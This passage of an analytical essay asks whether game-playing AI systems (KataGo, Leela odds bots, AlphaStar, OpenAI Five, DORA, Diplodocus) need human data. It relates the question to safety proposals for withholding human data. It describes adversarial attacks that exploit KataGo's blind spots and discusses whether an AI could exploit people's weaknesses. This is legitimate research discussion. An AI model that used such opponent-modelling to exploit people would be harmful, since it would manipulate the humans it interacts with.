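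The variations on the cyclic attack look much alike to a person, and Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur can defend against them virtually every time. KataGo evidently learned to recognise particular loops without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore the positions that expose a mistake. They suggest training against a varied population, as in league training, but did not test this. They also mention a separate 2024 study in which a network that was part transformer resisted cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable.

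### Would human games have prevented the weakness?

KataGo's training used almost no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a program that learns only from its own games. According to KataGo's documentation, the first 117 days of its main early run used no outside data, although Wu had built some knowledge of Go into the network's inputs. In its last 40 days, the run used a limited amount of outside data.

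This outside data mostly consisted of starting positions. The release note *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which 5% to 10% of the practice data began from human or other external positions. Training also occasionally included hints that a certain surprising move deserved a closer look. KataGo still played both sides from these positions, so it did not learn to copy human moves. Tseng and colleagues report that the later public run started 14% of its games from unusual positions, partly to help KataGo analyse human games. A separate KataGo network does predict human moves, but it is not part of the main run.

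The network that Wang and colleagues attacked continued from the early run, so human positions had probably influenced it, but it was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without the custom positions, and it was also vulnerable. Human starting positions therefore don't seem to cause or cure the weakness.

Neither team tested a program trained to copy human moves, so human games might have helped, though I expect only a little. Large loops are very rare in normal play, so human game records would contain few examples. KataGo's defensive training included examples chosen for this purpose, some of which Wu wrote by hand, and adversaries still found ways to beat it. People probably handle these loops well because they can apply a simple rule about captures to a shape they have never seen, and that rule is not written in game records.

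### What the adversary had to know

The adversary beat KataGo using a great deal of data about KataGo and none about people. That data made up for its lack of skill at Go. This suggests, but does not prove, that a system with equally good data about people could beat them while being worse at the game.

Training an adversary against a particular person would be much harder. Researchers cannot play a million games against one person, or find out what that person would do in any position they choose. Human opponents also learn from their defeats, whereas KataGo stayed fixed throughout the adversary's training. Even against a program, knowledge of an opponent's weaknesses goes out of date. After Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary to beat the improved KataGo, its win rate against the original fell from 97% to 56%.

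This supports part of the case for keeping human data out of an AI. If an AI needs detailed information about an opponent to exploit them, then an AI without human data can't exploit people. It could still beat them by playing well, as KataGo does in normal games.

### Playing chess without a piece

A grandmaster (a holder of chess's highest title) who starts a knight, rook or queen ahead should win with good play, so the minimax guarantee doesn't help the side giving odds.

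Suppose every move available to the side giving odds loses against perfect replies. If a loss counts as −1 and a win as +1, every move has a minimax value of −1, so minimax gives no reason to prefer one to another. But if the opponent will err and lose with probability q after a given move, that move's average result is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. A quiet move that leaves the opponent a 10% chance of error is worth −0.8, while giving up another pawn to create a complicated position with a 40% chance of error is worth −0.2. The second move is better, but a player needs some idea of q to know this.

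Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that produces a self-taught chess program, runs several odds-playing bots on the chess website Lichess. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. The bots do this with a setting called contempt, which makes a program play for a win against a weaker opponent.

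The results against strong players are striking:

- *Knight odds.* Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each player had 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move. In faster games, the bot scored 8.5 out of 9 against Fabiano Caruana, as the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.
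- *Rook odds.* Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 9.5–4.5, according to Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He had earlier lost 14–2 at knight odds and drawn a very fast match at queen odds.
- *Queen for knight.* Here the bot has no queen and its opponent is missing a knight. In Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), the bot scored over 86% after 300 games, mostly against international masters, the title below grandmaster. The organiser then allowed people an extra second per move.

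In most of these games, each player had only a few minutes. People make more mistakes under time pressure, and a computer needs only a second or two per move, so the bots would probably do worse in long games. Kaufman helped develop the bots, so his reports are not independent. But the matches were public, and Lenderman had a reasonable amount of time. The bots can beat very strong players from positions they should lose.

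### Where the bots' picture of a weak opponent comes from

Ordinary search is a poor way to find moves that people will answer badly. As a program searches more, it evaluates its moves against better replies, so every option looks more hopeless. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the odds bots improve with more search only up to a point, after which they start to play like the strongest ordinary programs, which are worse at odds chess.

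The paper's solution is to search the two sides differently. The program searches the opponent's options for a limited number of simulations and then freezes the probabilities it has assigned to each reply. It keeps searching its own options in full, so it looks for strong moves against an opponent that still makes mistakes. This method gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online.

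The imperfect opponent in this method is a version of Leela that has not searched very far. It models a fallible player but does not have to resemble a human one, so the bots' success does not show that they contain a model of humans.

People did help to tune the bots, though. Kaufman explains in *LeelaKnightOdds* that the first knight-odds bot got better as its settings were gradually adjusted while it played on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) credits his analysis of the bots' play and results with a large part in their improvement. Human opponents adapted as well. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024), Kaufman expects changes that would make it harder for players to repeat the same opening until the game becomes a memory test.

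The developers also trained special networks for odds games. It is unclear whether these networks learned from any human games, so their results cannot show whether human examples are necessary or useful.

Maia, a chess program trained entirely on human games from Lichess, gives some idea of what such examples could add. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts the exact move a person will play up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for versions of Leela. Leela does fairly well without studying people because good players often choose good moves. Maia's extra 10 percentage points come from human data, but they do not translate directly into wins, because an odds bot needs to predict errors and many of the moves Maia predicts correctly are not errors.

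Odds chess therefore shows that it is very valuable to know that an opponent will make mistakes, and roughly how often. It does not show how much more a program would gain from knowing which mistakes people tend to make. Developers who had never watched their bot play people would have to guess even how weak an opponent to assume. If they assumed too strong an opponent, the bot would play like an ordinary program and lose slowly, and if they assumed too weak a one, it would give up pieces for traps that a grandmaster would see at once.

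## What human players contributed to StarCraft II and Dota 2 agents

A Go program that starts with random moves still finishes its games, and one side wins, so it can learn from the results immediately. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, a player makes thousands of decisions before the game ends, and random decisions almost never form a plan. The best-known agents for both games therefore had help from people. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, learned from human replays, while OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, learned from a scoring system that its designers wrote.

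AlphaStar learned from human replays as well as self-play, yet researchers often cite it as proof that practice against artificial opponents is enough to prepare an agent to play people. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), for example, attributes AlphaStar's "superhuman performance" to "massive-scale self-play", which omits the replays and overstates the result.

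### AlphaStar's league and its results

StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army, and loses if all their buildings are destroyed. Players see only what their own units can see. They choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. At each step, AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible combinations of what to do, which units to use, where to act, and when to act next.

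AlphaStar's league consisted of main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main agents played 35% of their games against the current main agents, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against old opponents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. An exploiter added a copy of itself to the league once it was winning more than 70% of its games or reached its time limit.

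After 44 days of training, DeepMind entered AlphaStar's main agents anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online ranking system. The agents had a capped rate of action and a limited camera view like a person's. Vinyals and colleagues report ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the top division, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The final Protoss agent won 25 of its 30 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 of 30 each.

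The best human players were still stronger. Dario Wünsch, a professional who advised the project, had a rating of about 6,334, calculated the same way. AlphaStar's opponents did not know they were facing it, so they had little chance to look for weaknesses, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure how well the agent would hold up under repeated play. *TStarBot-X* later described one of AlphaStar's published games, in which a human player hid a worker, AlphaStar ignored it, and the player won with a surprise attack.

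### Where the replays entered

Human replays influenced AlphaStar's training in several places:

- *The starting point.* The agents began with behavioural cloning, which means training a model to copy the actions recorded in human data. They learned from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then from 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. Before any league play, the three resulting agents had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players.
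- *The penalty for straying.* Throughout league training, the algorithm penalised an agent when the probabilities it gave to its actions differed from those of the human-trained starting network.
- *The strategy statistic z.* For each replay, z records the first 20 buildings and units that the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In some practice games, a main agent received a z drawn at random from human data and earned extra reward for following it. On Battle.net, the agents played without z and chose their own strategies.
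- *The exploiters' resets.* Main exploiters went back to the human-trained network each time they added a copy to the league. League exploiters did so a quarter of the time.
- *The design of the network.* DeepMind chose and tuned the network's components according to how well they worked in the copying stage.

Every agent in the league was therefore derived from a model trained to imitate human play, and much of the variety among the artificial opponents came from people.

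### AlphaStar without human data

Vinyals and colleagues used an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system and compares the results, to measure how much the replays contributed. They trained simplified versions of AlphaStar on one map, playing only Protoss against Protoss, without exploiters. They rated each version by its results against a set of other programs, on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0.

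| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Copying people, with no practice games | 936 |
| Practice games, starting from the human-trained network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying | 1,400 |
| The same, with the statistic z as well | 1,540 |
| *For comparison:* the game's built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| *For comparison:* the game's built-in "elite" bot | 603 |

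The version trained without human data was worse than the game's "very easy" bot. When training started from an agent that had learned from human data, practice games added only 84 points. Penalizing the agent for straying from human play added another 380, probably because agents otherwise drifted away from useful human strategies before they had learned to improve on them.

Vinyals and colleagues explain the difficulty using the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training makes it less likely to try again. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The penalty and z keep the agent trying such strategies until it is good at them.

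The league also mattered, but less than human data. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain was 284 points, compared with a gap of 1,391 between the versions with no human data and with all of it. Plain self-play from the human starting point did almost as well as a mixture of current and past opponents, at 1,519 against 1,540. But agents trained by self-play forgot more of how to beat earlier versions. Averaged over training, they won 46% of games against the past version that was hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the mixture.

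An agent might still be able to learn StarCraft II without human data. The ablation runs lasted 10¹⁰ steps, while each main agent in the full league trained for about 17 times as long, based on *TStarBot-X*'s estimate of how many copies it contributed. The version without human data also had no substitute for the replays, such as the easier early games that helped the Generals.io agent. Many of the programs used to rate these versions had started from human play, so the ratings may favour agents familiar with human strategies. However, the version without human data rated below the "very easy" bot, which suggests that it had not learned the basics.

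### A league that lost its variety

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent built TStarBot-X to try to reproduce AlphaStar with much less computing. The agent played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map, and started by imitating the play in 309,571 human replays. The researchers first modeled their league on AlphaStar's, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

The agents improved steadily, but within five days nearly all of them relied on the same five kinds of unit, and the other Zerg units gradually disappeared from the league. An earlier attempt that ran for more than 20 days ended in much the same way. Changing the statistic z, which gives the main agent a human strategy to follow, also came to have little effect on what the agent did. Exploiters looking for new strategies face the same problem as the agent with its first aircraft.

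The researchers went back to human replays for more variety. They chose six sets, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as the flying Mutalisk or an early attack with workers. They trained a separate starting network on each set for use in a new kind of exploiter. They also wrote rules for a few critical moments, for example that the agent should prepare air defences when it sees signs that the enemy is building aircraft. The new league used a much wider range of units, but because the researchers changed several things at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the replays.

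In a small test, the final agent won nine of ten games against two players from the division below Grandmaster, who played their games in a row and could adapt between them. It lost the other game because it could not counter Lurkers, units that attack from underground.

The agent stayed closer to human play but improved much more slowly when it was rewarded for following a human opening in every practice game instead of in a quarter of them.

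AlphaStar's league may have been more varied than this. It processed data about 50 times faster, and its agents played all three races, which the Tencent researchers think encourages variety. But they found that in AlphaStar's games against people, its Zerg agent used only four kinds of unit against Zerg opponents. This match-up may reward a narrow style, in which case a narrow league is less of a failure.

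### Recent StarCraft II agents without replays

Work from 2026 has not settled whether an agent could reach AlphaStar's level without human replays. *Two-Bridge* (2026) trained agents from scratch on small StarCraft II scenarios in which units must cross a map and fight. The agents mostly performed poorly, but each trained for only 10 million steps, about a thousandth as many as in AlphaStar's ablation runs.

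Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had language models write StarCraft II programs instead. Each model received a description of the game, basic access to it and an empty file. It tested its program by playing, and the finished program played without the model's help. Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each played 16 games against the game's strongest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat, and won 16, 5 and 12 of them.

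Huang and Xiao did not test the programs against people. Their experiment also did not exclude human data, because language models learn from human text, which probably includes a good deal of StarCraft advice.

### OpenAI Five and the knowledge in a reward

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. It had no league and did not learn to copy people. Human games supplied only one minor statistic, the items people usually buy for each hero. When the designers randomly varied heroes' items during training, they drew the additions from these items.

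People contributed much more through the reward. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which the agent makes some 20,000 decisions, so a reward given only at the end says little about which decisions were good. The designers therefore also rewarded events that players generally agree are good and penalised bad ones, based on their own familiarity with the game. Some of the values were:

| Event | Reward |
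|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 |
| Gaining one unit of experience | +0.002 |
| Death of the hero | −1 |
| Each second in the wrong lane (path across the map) | −0.15 |

Berner and colleagues adjusted these rewards by subtracting the other team's average reward, which keeps them zero-sum. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes earn far more late in the game. Gaining 1,000 gold is worth 6 points at the start, but only 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3 after half an hour.

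The third adjustment, "team spirit", shared rewards among teammates. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is m, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τm

where τ is the level of team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 2 points and the other four earn nothing, so that m = 0.4. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.52 and each of the others receives 0.12. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.4. The designers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training, so that heroes learned individual skills before the reward made them share everything.

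The designers also simplified the game by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and removing a few items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules determined which items and abilities each hero acquired.

Berner and colleagues tested how much the detailed reward mattered by training a small version of the agent on wins and losses alone. It learned far more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. The agent could therefore learn much of the game without the detailed reward. Whether it could also have reached the champions' level is unknown, because the experiment was much smaller than the main training run.

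### How people beat OpenAI Five

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, partly to find out whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit it. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

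Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once. Some teams may have found a method that worked repeatedly, but the totals don't show how they played.

The weakness of earlier versions of OpenAI Five is clearer. They favored large group fights and often won quickly if these went well. If the opposing team avoided early fights and collected resources, they fell behind and could not recover. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two of three games to the professional Team Secret, then lost to two more strong teams at The International, Dota 2's world championship. All four losses lasted more than 38 minutes, while the win took 17.

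Later versions learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were behind, through more self-play and changes to the system. They did not train on the games lost to people. Berner and colleagues also trained a second agent from scratch for two months, with the same reward and the final settings. It won more than 98% of its games against the final version of the first agent, which had defeated OG.

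### Exploration or knowledge of people?

Human data could have solved the exploration problem for these agents by leading them to good strategies they would almost never have found by chance, or it could have taught them how people in particular play. The difference matters for the safety proposals because, if the replays only helped with exploration, developers could replace them with, for example, a well-designed reward or easier practice games, and the agent might beat people just as often.

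OpenAI Five is good evidence that exploration was the main problem in Dota 2. Its reward was based on facts about the game, such as the value of gold and towers, and contained almost no information about what a human opponent would do. The penalty for being in the wrong lane is closer to a human custom, but the final agent still moved its heroes around the map much more often than people do. In StarCraft II, the failure of the version of AlphaStar without human data also suggests trouble with exploration, since it couldn't play well enough for knowledge of people to help.

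But the replays may have done more than help AlphaStar explore. Its starting network was a model of human play, trained to predict what a person would do next. The penalty then kept all the agents in the league somewhat close to human play, so the main agents practised against human-like opponents for 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues say they used the data both to help with exploration and to make the agent robust against the ways people are likely to play.

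The AlphaStar experiments cannot show whether training without human data makes an agent weaker against people. The ablation tested agents only against other programs, and every version that played people on Battle.net had learned from human data.

A better test would use two agents, one trained with replays of human games and the other with an aid that contains no information about how people play, such as recordings of games between programs. Researchers would train both until they were equally strong against each other and against a wide range of programs, then have them play people. If the replay-trained agent won 70% of its games against professionals and the other won 55%, the extra wins would probably come from knowing how people play. If they did equally well, the replays probably helped only with exploration.

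A test that needs less compute would be to train the agent until it has mastered a wide range of strategies, then remove the penalty for straying from human play and let it keep practising. If the penalty had only helped with exploration, the agent should do just as well against people as before. If it became stronger against programs but weaker against people, it had lost information about how people play.

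## Diplomacy without messages, with two players and with seven

Nobody has tested two equally strong StarCraft II agents against people, one trained with human data and the other without. Researchers at Meta came closer to this comparison with the board game Diplomacy. They entered DORA, an agent trained without any human games, in a tournament against human players, alongside related agents that had learned from human data. Diplomacy also has a two-player version with the same map and rules, so the researchers could use one training method both in a purely competitive game and in a game where players need each other's help.

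### How the game works

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Seven players start with three or four centres each, and one army or fleet for each centre. A player who controls 18 centres wins. On each turn, the players write an order for every unit they control, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or help carry an army across water.

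All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally fails unless a second unit supports it. Players may support anyone's units, which makes cooperation valuable, but the support order must name the exact move. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk or send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders.

Experienced players often agree to a draw because they combine to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. In most of the experiments, a player's score in a draw is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Three surviving players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

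The scores always add up to 100%, so all seven players cannot gain together. But two of them can help each other gain at the expense of the other five, so Diplomacy resembles a mixed-motive game, where players both compete and benefit from cooperation. The two-player version, France against Austria, leaves nobody to cooperate with. It is zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee applies.

In both versions, a unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. Earlier agents handled this by learning from people. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes one of them, SearchBot, which started with a network trained to copy above-average players in 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy. On each turn, SearchBot considered only the orders that this network rated most likely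 for each player. It then calculated an approximate equilibrium for that turn, assuming everyone would play like the network afterwards. In 116 anonymous games on the website, SearchBot's average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it ranked 17th of 901 players.

### How DORA learned without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, replaced the human games with self-play. DORA stands for "Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration". It has two neural networks, which started with random settings. One proposes orders for a position, and the other estimates the score that each player can expect from it. On each turn of a practice game, the program went through the following steps:

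1. *Propose orders.* The program drew 250 combinations of orders for each player from the proposal network and kept the 50 most likely.
2. *Search one turn ahead.* It looked for an equilibrium among these candidates, using the value network to judge the positions they led to. It did this by regret matching, which favours choices with high regret, as Pluribus's training did.
3. *Look for orders it had missed.* It took a promising combination, picked a random place on the map and changed the orders of the units around it. It tried about 1,000 such variations for a player. If the best one was clearly better than the player's current strategy, the program added it to the candidates and recalculated the equilibrium. This is the "double oracle" step.
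4. *Play.* It usually followed the equilibrium but sometimes picked a random candidate, so that it would see a wider range of positions.
5. *Learn.* It trained the proposal network to suggest the orders that the equilibrium favoured, and trained the value network towards the result of the search.

The last step follows the rule

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r + γ Σ σ(a)V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current position, r is any reward received there, σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of a combination of everyone's orders, and s′ is the position it leads to. The sum runs over the combinations. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose a player's current estimate is 0.30, and the equilibrium leads to a position worth 0.50 with probability 0.6 and to one worth 0.20 with probability 0.4. The search result is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4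 × 0.20 = 0.38. With α = 0.1, no immediate reward and no discounting, the estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.308.

The double-oracle step deals with the exploration problem that human replays addressed in StarCraft II. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a real two-player game in which their agent played France against a person. Austria had two combinations of orders, out of more than four million valid ones, that would trap and destroy a French army, but the agent rated its own position highly. The human players quickly noticed these combinations, while a program picking at random would be very unlikely to find either.

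Changing a few neighbouring units at a time works better because units close together usually have to act together. In the two-player game, an agent trained without the double-oracle step had an Elo rating of 927. Adding the step with random combinations raised this to 956, and using local changes instead raised it to 1,023. Here the researchers built in an assumption about maps, but no information about how people play. Unlike the designers of OpenAI Five, they gave DORA no rewards for intermediate achievements.

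### DORA against people with two players

Bakhtin and colleagues invited top players of the two-player version to face DORA. The five who took part ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th on webDiplomacy, and they could play unlimited practice games first. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 games as France, which players consider much the harder side. It averaged 87% overall, with a standard error of 6 points.

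Some of this was luck, which the researchers partly corrected for. A good Diplomacy strategy has to be partly random, since a predictable player is easy to counter. After each turn, the researchers compared how well DORA's orders did against the opponent's with the average for all the orders it might have chosen, and subtracted the difference from the result. This lowered the overall average to 78% and the average as France to 66%. None of the five players won more than half of their games, but none played enough games for a reliable individual result.

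DORA was still far from an equilibrium strategy. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent that started from DORA's own networks and could calculate DORA's likely orders in every position. It won 90.5% of its games against DORA, and 85.8% when DORA also used the double-oracle step during play. As with KataGo, an agent that beats the best people can still lose badly to an opponent with enough information about it.

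### DORA with seven players

The researchers then trained DORA for the seven-player game, again without human data, using a smaller network to save time. They tested it in games that set one copy of an agent against six copies of another. They also trained a "human-start" agent, which began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. Throughout training, its candidate orders came from the original human-trained network. Equally strong agents would score 14.3% in each row of the table.

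| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each do badly among copies of the other, so neither is simply the stronger agent. A lone SearchBot scores close to zero against six DORAs, and a lone DORA against six SearchBots scores less than 14.3%, which would be an equal share among seven players.

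The second training run, which differed from the first only in its random starting point, is the best evidence about the cause. Each run's player scored far below average when it was alone among six copies of the other run's player. If one had been stronger, it should have scored above average. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the two runs probably settled on different equilibria, each of which works well only among players who share it.

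Some of DORA's weakness may still come from lack of training. Another agent, trained from scratch without the double-oracle step, scored 3.5% against six SearchBots. Brief further training with the step raised this to 8.0%. More computing might therefore have improved DORA's score beyond 11.0%, but better play alone would not make two separate runs of DORA compatible.

### Why strangers fail to cooperate

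Suppose a French army and a German army are both next to a province held by an enemy army. Either can attack with the other's support. If both attack, they block each other, and if both order support, nobody attacks. Assume for simplicity that France and Germany each gain 1 when the attack succeeds, whoever carries it out.

| | Germany attacks | Germany supports |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | 0 | 1 |
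| **France supports** | 1 | 0 |

There are two good equilibria here, and the rules give no reason to prefer one. Players who meet regularly can settle on either as a convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, each of which works only if the other players use it too.

Suppose the alliance depends on three such choices: who attacks and who supports, which of two provinces to attack, and whether to strike in spring or autumn. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible conventions, and all eight work equally well if both players follow the same one. An agent that practises with copies of itself will settle on one of them, and its score doesn't show that other players might use a different one. If a stranger has independently settled on one of the eight, the chance that the two match on all three choices is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. With ten such choices, the chance is 1 in 1,024.

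Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, and it did not stop Pluribus in six-player poker, where the rules forbid alliances.

Human data can show an agent which convention people have adopted, which it cannot work out from the rules. In the follow-up to DORA, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that self-play cannot guarantee good cooperation with people even with unlimited computing. In their clearest example, agents that developed a way to communicate among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained.

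Starting from human games helps, but the agent still gradually drifts from human conventions, because self-play does not favour a human convention over another that works as well among the agent's own copies. In the 2021 experiments, the agent that started from human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. A version that could revise the candidate orders it practised with did worse, scoring 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

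### Keeping an agent close to human play

A remedy is to penalise the agent whenever it strays from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built such a penalty into the search itself, in a method they call piKL. Each player in the calculation maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

where π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, u(π) is their expected score given what the others do, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose the action, according to a behavioural-cloning model. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when π and τ are the same and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is very large, the player copies people, and if it is zero, the player cares only about the score.

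When the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best π(a) under this formula is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the average score that action a brings. For example, suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B scores 0.1 more on average.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | more than 99.9% |

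With a small λ, the agent readily departs from human habits when another move is clearly better, so the penalty mainly affects close decisions. In the example of the French and German armies, where both ways of attacking are equally good, even a small penalty makes the agent favour the one that people use. The other players in the calculation face the same penalty, so they favour it too, which makes the human convention the better choice for everyone.

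Jacob and colleagues tested this in no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as the behavioural-cloning model did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. With λ = 0.001, it predicted people better and scored about 5% higher than a search without the penalty. DORA matched human orders only 29.1% of the time.

Bakhtin and colleagues used this idea to train a new agent, Diplodocus. Their version of the search, DiL-piKL, allows for differences between players by drawing each player's λ from a set of values in every round of the calculation. Some of the simulated players therefore stick closely to human habits, while others mostly pursue the best score. Diplodocus models the other players as this mixture but chooses its own orders with a very low λ, usually 0.0001. On the first turn it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more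 human.

The training closely followed DORA's, with DiL-piKL in place of regret matching. The networks first learned from about 46,000 human games, and the penalty for departing from human play applied throughout self-play. The researchers left out the double-oracle step because the human-trained model already supplied enough variety. They trained Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

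Before testing the agents on people, the researchers ran games with seats filled at random from a pool of agents, most of which relied on human data. Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. DORA, retrained with the same network design, averaged 13%. An agent that started from human games but had no penalty for straying from human play averaged 15%, and a version that always drew its candidate moves in training from the human-trained network averaged 20%. AlphaStar's penalty for straying mostly seemed to help with exploration, but in Diplomacy the penalty also keeps the agent to conventions that other players understand.

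### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an AI but not which. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid them by the hour rather than by results. Four agents played 50 games each: DORA, the two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which the researchers had trained to play a best response to a behavioural-cloning model of people. In BRBot's practice games, one player was trained only to maximise its score while the other six imitated people.

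The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the four agents, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which account for the strength of the opponents and the country a player was given.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
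| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

The error margins are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that these results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The results alone also do not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of about √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7. Its lead over DORA is much more convincing, at 14 points with a standard error of about √(4² + 3²) = 5. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

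DORA's 13% score is close to the average for a person. The six human players in its games shared the remaining 87%, an average of 14.5% each, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Eleven people ranked below DORA. Without any human data, DORA played about as well as ordinary players but could not match the experts. Related agents that used human data scored roughly twice as high and did match them.

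This is not a perfectly controlled comparison. DORA and Diplodocus had the same network design and opponents and a similar training method, but they used different search methods and explored new orders differently. They also differed in several uses of human data at once, since Diplodocus had a human starting point, a penalty for straying from human play, and a model of its opponents. BRBot, which was trained specifically to exploit how people play, beat DORA by 10 points, about twice the standard error. This suggests that modelling opponents helps a lot. BRBot's weakness was that it trained against a behavioural-cloning model that blunders more than real people do, and an agent trained this way can come to rely on mistakes that human opponents do not make.

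### What DORA got wrong

Three Diplomacy experts each reviewed seven tournament games by each of the four agents, without being told which agent had played. All three judged DORA weak, and their comments suggest three different reasons.

Some of DORA's play was simply bad. One expert criticised its openings and its defence, and another saw easily avoidable mistakes even when DORA was working alone. Human conventions would not necessarily have helped with these faults. Its seven-player training may have been too short or its network too small.

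It also struggled to cooperate. Two experts complained that it failed to offer useful support to potential allies, although the third thought some of its support orders were good signals. This is roughly what one would expect of a player with unfamiliar conventions.

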